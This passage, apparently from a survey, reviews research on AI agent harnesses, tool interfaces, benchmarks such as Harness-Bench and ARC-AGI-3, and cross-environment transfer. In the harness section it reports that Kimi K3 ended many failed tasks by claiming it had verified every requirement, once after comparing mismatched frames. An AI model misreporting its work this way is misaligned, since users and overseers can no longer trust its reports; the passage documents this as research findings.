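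However, the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. Once Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the best command-line agent, which used GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the final checks to decide which commands were missing, so 69.3% is an upper estimate. The screen and command-line agents also ran in different harnesses. Even so, the reversal shows that a large gap between two forms can come from the tools rather than the model.

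The same problem explains why other comparisons disagree. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), leading screen agents succeeded on 39% to 45% of PowerPoint tasks and an agent using an API on 62%, but the API agent also had a ready-made set of PowerPoint instructions from Anthropic. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents beat screen agents on 45 phone tasks that the researchers had chosen to suit the command line. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents succeeded more often than the command-line agent on 343 desktop tasks, but the command-line agent was faster.

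Some tasks are practical through one interface but not another. In Bechard and colleagues' study, an administrator had to act as another user in ServiceNow, which took two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent found what looked like the right address and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depended on the browser's cookies.

An agent can be competent in both the terminal and the browser and still lose much of the benefit of having both by choosing badly between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 ServiceNow tasks only in the terminal and 51 others only in the browser, so an agent that always chose the better one would have completed 89% of the tasks. When the model had both, it completed 72%, slightly less than with either one alone. It used the browser for 82% of its calls, even for filtering records, which takes a few calls in a terminal and 30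 to 50 in a browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did benefit from having both, completing 83% of the tasks, compared with 79% in the terminal alone and 78% in the browser alone.

### Predicting what an environment will do

All these forms have something in common: an action changes the environment, and the agent has to anticipate the result. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained models to make that prediction. Where an agent chooses the next action, this kind of model predicts the next observation:

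*ô*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *o*<sub>≤t</sub>, *a*<sub>≤t</sub>)

Here *c* describes the environment, *o* is the observations so far and *a* is the actions so far, including the latest. The work covers seven kinds of environment: MCP tools, web search, software engineering, terminals, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the screen, not images.

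After RL on terminal data alone, the model also became better at predicting other environments, with its score rising by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in search and 5.0 with MCP tools. Software engineering is close to terminal work, since both involve running commands and reading error messages, but search and MCP tools look quite different. The model may have learned something general, such as keeping track of how one action affects the next result. The RL may also have drawn out existing knowledge of the other environments. In the Qwen Team's main training process, RL follows two earlier stages with data from many environments, and the terminal-only run may have begun at the same point.

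These are gains in prediction, not action. In the bottle shop, the model would see the call that replaces B-17 with B-23 and have to predict the shop's reply. It could do so perfectly even if the call were wrong because the customer had asked for a green bottle. The Qwen Team also reports that agents did better on seven benchmarks when they learned to predict environments before learning to act in them. This shows that learning to predict can help agents act, but not that practice in a terminal makes them better at using MCP tools.

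## How much of an agent's competence belongs to its harness?

Two agents with the same model and nearly the same tools can perform very differently because of their harnesses. The harness also manages instructions and memory, determines which errors reach the model and ends the run. Suppose the bottle shop's database stops responding during the swap. One harness waits a minute and returns a timeout error to the model, which can then check whether the order has changed. Another waits forever, so the customer gets neither the bottle nor a reply.

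*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to edit a picture with the image program GIMP. In two harnesses, it wrote a command that left GIMP waiting for input. The shell in one harness, PI, has no time limit by default, so the command never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no picture. The other harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out its mistake and finished within 11 minutes. The model was partly lucky, because the stalled command had already saved the picture.

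Rules for stopping a run can matter just as much. OpenHands, an open-source harness, ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was calling the editing tool without a required argument. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. Kimi K3 did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

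The harness rarely makes the repair itself. When Li and colleagues examined 192 signs of failure in pairs of runs, the model had started the response on its own in 180 cases. A harness can't easily supply good judgment about when a task is finished, either. Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks in openJiuwen on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of difficult command-line work, and in 35 of them it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. openJiuwen usually prompts the model to check its work again before it finishes, but this extra check didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs the researchers read. In one task, the model had to design a games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 60 of its own simulation with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference and reported success. When openJiuwen prompted it to check again, the model repeated the same comparison.

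### Seven harnesses and ten models

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records. A program divides each task into three to seven parts and checks the finished files. The score is

*Q* = *g* × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)

where *x* is 1 if a part passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The factor *g* is normally 1, but becomes 0 if the agent does something forbidden, such as disclosing sensitive data. In one sales-data task, an agent that gets everything right except a report with a weight of 0.21 scores 0.79. The table shows average scores out of 100. The last two columns give the difference between each model's best and worst harness, first in average score and then in the percentage of tasks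 completed in full.

| Model | OpenCode | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Goose | Nanobot | Score gap | Full-success gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.9 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
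| GLM-5.3 | 70.3 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.5 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 60.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
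| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 25.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 | 16.1 |

The gap is between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B. Nanobot and Goose account for much of this. Nanobot was the worst harness for six of the ten models, and without these two harnesses, Qwen's gap falls to 6.8 points and Gemma's to less than one. Chance also plays a part, because each model attempted each task only once in each harness. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.6-point gap runs from about 3 to 10 points, so differences of two or three points between harnesses mean little.

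One of Nanobot's problems is how it manages memory. In 38 of 237 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it shortened the conversation so aggressively that it replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had seen the result. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of a program and didn't write any code until its 46th request.

Stronger models' average scores varied less across harnesses. The correlation between a model's average and its variation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Full success showed no such pattern, with a correlation of +0.16. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet it fully completed 23% of the tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes. A small omission lowers the average only slightly but rules out full success. On one task about expense rules, the agent made the right main decisions in 64 of the 70 combinations of model and harness, but in 21 of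 those 64 it failed to cite an exception that the instructions required.

To find combinations that do unusually well or badly, Yao and colleagues calculate an interaction residual:

*I* = (score of the pair) − (model's average) − (harness's average) + (overall average)

For Kimi-K3 in Claude Code, the pair scored 60.01. Kimi-K3 averaged 66.03 across all the harnesses, Claude Code averaged 65.89 across all the models, and the overall average was 64.95. Both were a little better than average, so if their effects simply added up, the pair would have scored 64.95 + 1.08 + 0.94 = 66.97. It scored almost 7 points less:

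*I* = 60.01 − 66.03 − 65.89 + 64.95 = −6.96

(The figure is −6.95 before rounding.) The residual depends on which other models are in the comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash seems to suit Goose well, with a residual of +4.6, but this falls to +1.9 without Qwen, which lowers Goose's average.

Part of Qwen's trouble in Goose was that it called tools that didn't exist. Goose offers a shell and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In 261 inspected runs, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were to `read` or `read_file`. It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a tool for reading files. Other models used Goose's shell to read the files. This looks like the failure of expression that Liu and colleagues found when models called tools by names that a new schema had removed. But these calls can't explain the whole gap, because in a smaller sample Qwen recovered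 from nearly all its tool errors. In several tasks, it got the information it needed and worked out what to do, but then kept deliberating and never wrote the required plan.

Choosing the best harness for each model helps less than the gaps suggest. Yao and colleagues chose harnesses on one set of tasks and tested them on another. Choosing a harness for each model, rather than using one for all, changed average scores by less than 0.2 points in either direction, though it raised full success by about 2.6 points.

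### Can a harness change which model looks better?

Li and colleagues found that which of two models did better on Terminal-Bench 4 depended on the harness. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each model completed.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be chance, since each model attempted each task once, but its deficit of 19 tasks in PI is too large to be chance. PI has only four tools and no default time limit, and GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its shell commands. So GPT-6 Astra could do without a default limit, which other models may need. It also cost less in PI, at $4.66 per task, than in DeepSeek Harness, where it cost $19.94 per task and completed fewer tasks.

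Studies disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that scores in *Agents' Last Exam* varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness moved success by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5. These results depend on how much the chosen harnesses and models differ, so neither study establishes how much of an agent's competence belongs to its harness in general. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order in each of three mature harnesses on long AI research tasks, and the harness mostly affected how much their results varied between runs.

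Starace (2026) tested whether better models depend less on the harness in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, and published the predictions before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Five models answered 139 of them in three harnesses. The baseline harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second had it write a complete plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness, excluding runs that failed because of a technical fault.

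| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. It answered 56% correctly in the baseline harness and 84% in the one with three roles. The baseline also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the tools may explain as much of the 28-point gap as the way the work was organized. Counting the technical failures as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The other two harnesses had identical tools, so Gemini's results on the harder questions are more informative. It scored 86% in the harness that planned first and 75% in the one with three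 roles.

### Do models work best in their makers' harnesses?

If training makes particular tools familiar, a model should do well in software built around those tools. Anthropic makes this case for its built-in tools, as noted earlier, and adds that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with them. In the documentation for its patch tool, which edits files, OpenAI tells developers not to describe the arguments because the model can already construct them. In its guide to an older model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI says it trained the model more on tools passed through a dedicated API field, and recommends that developers pass tools only through that field.

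Tests of complete harnesses give mixed results. According to Yao and colleagues, AgencyBench (2026) found that proprietary models performed best in their makers' own agent software. In Yao and colleagues' own tests, all three GPT-5.6 models scored about 2 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's Claude Code, while both DeepSeek models did best in Codex. Li and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with the same models in four other harnesses.

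| Model and benchmark | Maker's harness | Average of four others | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, general terminal tasks | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude, professional tasks | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Claude, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT, general terminal tasks | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT, professional tasks | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

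The maker's harness was the best in only two of the six rows. This is a demanding test, because the highest of four noisy scores will often beat a fifth by luck. The maker's harness beat the average of the others in five rows, so it looks like a safe choice even if it is often not the best.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing each model's associated harness with the same neutral one, Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed for testing models. Over 570 cases, DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its associated harness than in Inspect and GLM scored 6.8 points lower, while Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in Claude Code than in any of three harnesses not built by a model's maker, although the lead over OpenCode was less than a point.

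These results are compatible with what the companies say about their tools. Training may well make a model better at calling a particular editing tool, but other harnesses can offer the same tool, and a harness also sets time limits, shortens conversations and controls when the agent stops.

A harness that suits one model can also disadvantage others in a test. According to Starace, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do.

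### Does a tuned harness help with other tasks and models?

Skills can also transfer through the harness, without any change to the model. If developers improve a harness by studying an agent's failures on some tasks, the changes may help with new tasks or with another model, or they may help only on those tasks. Several research groups now use a model to tune harnesses this way automatically.

In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a minimal harness with a short prompt and a single tool, the shell. GPT-5.4 attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python software. The same model then used records of those attempts to propose changes to the harness. A "generalization gate" barred any change that mentioned a particular task, test or piece of the software under repair. It would reject a rule that widens one named branch of a program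 to handle one more format, but allow a general rule for deciding whether to fix a shared function or only the place that calls it.

After five rounds, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on the other 450 tasks and with a model that was not used in the tuning.

| Model | Harness | 50 tuning tasks | 450 new tasks | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Minimal | 54.0% | 51.6% | 51.8% |
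| GPT-5.4 | Tuned | 66.0% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 68.0% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tuned | 76.0% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

On the new tasks, GPT-5.4 kept nearly three-quarters of its gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall gain of 3.8 points is weaker evidence because, with one run per task, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no such benefit. They tuned harnesses with AHE, an earlier method, on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best harness on 10 others, and tested it on 34 new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% before and after. Even on the tasks used for tuning, making five attempts and keeping one that passed the tests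 worked much better than changing the harness.

The tuning method explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran AHE on their own benchmark, where it raised GPT-5.4's success on new tasks by 3.1 points, compared with 8.8 for HarnessCompass. The gate alone produced a gain of 6.8 points. When they added the model's reports of problems with the harness as evidence, success on the tuning tasks rose further but success on new tasks fell by 2.6 points, so a harness, like a model, can overfit to its tuning tasks. Success on new tasks recovered once they tuned the code and the written guidance separately and merged the useful changes.

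The new tasks were also closer to the old ones in HarnessCompass. The 500 tasks come from only twelve software projects, and 231 come from Django. A random sample of 50 would include about 23 Django tasks, so most of the test tasks came from projects the harness had already been tuned on. The gate forbids rules about particular projects, but advice on how to edit and test code may still suit these projects better than others. Terminal-Bench's tasks are more varied, so its test probably required transfer to less similar tasks.

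Zhang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, while Wang and colleagues set it to high. A model that reasons at length may already plan and check its work without being prompted to, so it would gain less from a better harness.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. Two other results make this doubtful as a complete explanation. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 tasks in one harness and 19 in another. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from a method that checks each change on a separate set of tasks and keeps the harness that does best there. The flat average could also hide a modest benefit, because with 34 tasks, two runs of each and three models, its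 standard error is roughly 4 or 5 points. Wang and colleagues found large gains in long games, but there the agent kept revising its harness for the game it was playing, so those gains show adaptation to one game rather than transfer to others.

The gains in HarnessCompass are harder to interpret because they are measured from a minimal harness. In *Beyond the Model*, moving two models from a minimal harness to fuller ones, including Claude Code, raised their scores by 6 to 9 points without automatic tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have benefited from features that any ordinary coding harness provides, since Zhang and colleagues compared its results only with those from the minimal harness.

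## Can agents handle tools and environments they have never met?

It is hard to find tasks that are really new to a tuned harness, and even harder to find tasks that are new to the model itself, because it has trained on much of the internet. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's tests, which use puzzles where a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the model has to apply to another grid. Models receive the grids as numbers. The foundation's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't name the puzzles or say which number meant which colour, but the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

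One remedy is to invent a tool, so that researchers can be sure no model has seen its code. But what the tool does may still be familiar. For example, the bottle shop's `change_order_item` is invented but resembles the order tools of many real shops.

Researchers can also use tools that came out after the model's training, but these often give access to services the model already knows, as GitHub's MCP server does. Public tools are an unrepresentative sample, too. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) collected 5,588 server configurations, removed the ones that needed a key to an outside service, and kept 70 working servers with 527 tools. A public collection can't include the tools a model is least likely to have seen, which are the ones companies build for their own use.

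The strictest remedy is to keep the environment's rules secret, so the agent has to discover them by acting. The tasks must also stay secret, because a published task can end up in the next model's training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation therefore reports record scores only on tasks it has not published.

### Unseen tools in 2023

Early studies tested less demanding kinds of novelty. In *ToolAlpaca* (2023), Tang and colleagues used language models to simulate more than 400 tools and generate examples of their use, then fine-tuned two small models on the examples. These models could use tools missing from the examples about as well as GPT-3.5 could. In *ToolLLM* (2023), Qin and colleagues worked with more than 16,000 real APIs. Their fine-tuned model had some success with new requests for familiar tools, new tools from familiar categories, and tools from new categories.

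These results showed that training a model on many tools can help it use others, but "unseen" only meant that the tools were absent from fine-tuning. The models' original training may have included documentation for the same APIs or similar ones. Qin and colleagues also had another language model judge whether the agent had succeeded, which is weaker evidence than checking the final state of a database.

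### Hundreds of real tools

Later benchmarks use larger sets of working tools. *MCP-Universe* (2025) has tasks in six domains on 11 real MCP servers. The tasks require many calls and evidence from several places, and they produce long contexts. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) credits *MCP-Universe* with identifying the "unknown-tools" problem, in which agents don't know exactly how to use a server's tools.

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. Each task comes with distractors, plausible tools that the agent doesn't need, so the agent has to find the right ones. MCP-Atlas argues that some earlier benchmarks, with fewer than 250 tasks, are too small for reliable comparisons. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 5 points with LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks and 1.6 points with 1,000.

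*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), usually called Toolathlon, covers 32 applications and 604 tools. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. The main problems were long contexts and errors in tool calls. Much newer models scored slightly lower on the unaltered tasks that Xu and colleagues sampled. That sample was small and may have been harder than the whole benchmark, so the scores don't show that progress has stopped.

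τ²-bench has far fewer tools. The unfamiliar part is a set of telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as the settings of a phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. In Liu and colleagues' tests with the original schemas, a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed about half of the tasks on both MCP-Atlas and the retail part of τ²-bench.

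MAVEN tests unfamiliar combinations of steps. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) describes MAVEN's tasks as long science and engineering problems that mix symbolic reasoning, calculation and tool calls, with checks at several points. In *MAVEN* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b scored 71.0% with extra software that made it break each problem into steps and verify the results. It earned 67.4 of the 70 points available for using tools, so most of its wrong answers probably came from something other than tool use.

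It is hard to tell from these scores how much unfamiliarity matters. A model may fail on Toolathlon because the task is long, or on MCP-Atlas because of the distractors. It may also succeed because it already knew the service behind the tool. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would need pairs of equally difficult tasks, one with familiar tools and one with unfamiliar tools.

### Games without instructions

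ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest benchmark, consists of 135 simple video games in which the agent can use even less of its prior knowledge. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts. It gets no explanation of what the keys do, which objects it controls or how to win, and its prompt contains little more than an instruction to try to win the game.

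Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also required that random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for some opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first attempt.

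To check that two games were really different, the designers compared the lengths of programs that could solve them. They considered the games too similar if

length of one program for both ≤ ½ × (length of program A + length of program B).

Suppose a 100-line program solves one game and a 140-line program solves another. If a single program of 120 lines or fewer solves both, the two solutions have much in common. This rule works for comparing the foundation's own games, but it can't show that a game is unlike everything in a model's training data.

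The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 others to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The unpublished games are harder and share few rules with the published ones.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes in the game. Its reasoning between moves doesn't count. For each level,

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* ÷ *a*)²),

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median number for people who completed the level. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.) An agent that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25% for the level. The score for a game with *n* levels gives more weight to the later ones:

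game score = (1 × *S*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n* × *S*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The result can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

The score isn't a percentage of games won. In a six-level game, an agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as people take scores 25%, because of the squaring. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6 ÷ 21, or 29%.

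### From under 1% to nearly everything

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. An agent that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then stopped would have scored 4.8%, so the models were failing or wasting moves even on the easiest levels. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

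Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). All of these scores come from the unpublished games.

These scores also come from a standard harness used for every company's models, which discards a model's reasoning after each move, except for any notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning between moves and compact a long conversation. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

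ARC Prize now tests models in a second harness, the provider adapter, which includes these features. The table shows each model's best score in the two harnesses. The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
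| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness in November.)

These models can nearly always work out the rules and win if they can keep their own reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. It also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more actions than people, even after the models learned to win. However, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for one person's attempt.

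Models had already exceeded their official scores when run in other harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model identified the objects in a game, wrote the rules as a program, checked the program against everything that had happened so far and used it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% this way, with no further training. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

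The 99% score is on the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study while designing a harness. To make this point, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves. Zeng and colleagues also used Fable 5 to rerun the games on which Opus had scored below 80, and kept the better result.

Researchers disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes their failures to the difficulty of seeing shapes in a grid of numbers. The foundation argues that reading the grid was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model process earlier frames with Python code, which may have helped it see what was in them. The harness's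 benefit also did not transfer to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without it.

### Learning during the game or practising beforehand

A high score on secret games could mean that the model learned each game's rules as it played, or that it had practised on many similar games. The secrecy prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but a company could generate thousands of lookalike games, have a model solve them and train it on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, either deliberately or by accident. The foundation can exclude harnesses built for its games from the official results, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

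There is good evidence of learning during play. A model's parameters don't change while it plays, and the adapter adds no facts about the game beyond what the model has already seen and thought. Keeping its earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, and the gain should have been much smaller if the model had known the rules from training. Some of the gain may come from remembering a plan, though, rather than what it had learned about the rules.

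ARC Prize also observed that, in the standard harness, the model kept notes on the positions of objects, what each control did and which steps remained, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards. It later added rules for combat and patrolling guards, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Building up the rules in stages suggests that the model was working them out, not just recognizing a familiar game.

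Evidence also suggests that preparation helps. In the foundation's competition, entrants' systems run without internet access on games that nobody outside a small group has seen. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the competition uses different games and lets entrants design their own software. But a system designed for this benchmark can evidently do well on games it has never seen, so a high score doesn't prove that a system's skills work everywhere.

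A model that does well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can still do badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even though both require finding a hidden rule. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but at 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude may have had more practice at games, or it may be better at exploring and remembering what it finds. The list doesn't include the harness each model used, so different harnesses could also explain part of the gap.

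The scores may reflect both learning and preparation. Practice on many games could teach a model how to explore a new game and learn its rules, for example by trying each key once and noting what changes. That would be wider transfer than Cobbe and colleagues found in CoinRun, where every level had the same rules. However, all 135 games have the same kind of grid and the same few controls. The scores are therefore strong evidence that the best agents can learn new rules in a format they may know well, but weaker evidence that they could do so in an unfamiliar format.

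Games are also simpler than most environments where agents work. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, was impressed by how GPT-6 Astra modeled the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

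Unlike a player of these games, an agent with real tools usually gets a description of each tool. It still has to discover whatever the description leaves out, such as a rule that the shop cancels a customer's discount when an item changes. An agent can safely experiment in the games, since a wrong move loses only a few points and the agent can often undo it, but an experiment in the shop would change a real customer's order.

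## Does training in one environment improve performance in others?

Outsiders can't see what a company trained its model on, so researchers can get clearer evidence of transfer by training a model in one environment themselves and measuring how its scores change in others. Two studies from early 2026 did this with reinforcement learning. In one, scores rose slightly in most of the other environments, and in the second, they fell in nearly all of them.

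### Five environments, tested against each other

Xi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in five text environments. WebShop simulates an online shop, and ALFWorld simulates a household. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items as in Minecraft, and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid to find and handle objects. They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. The table shows the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

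| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

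On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of about 8%. The 3B model's ratio was about 7%.

Fifteen of the 20 scores in other environments went up, but more than half of the net gain was in BabyAI, where training elsewhere added about 11 points on average. Without BabyAI as a test, the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills transfer more easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these environments need little background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA scores fell slightly on average. Both environments are strict about which actions they accept and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

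Despite the low ratio, the models learned more than how to do particular tasks. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on harder tasks. What it learned worked across WebShop but helped little in other environments.

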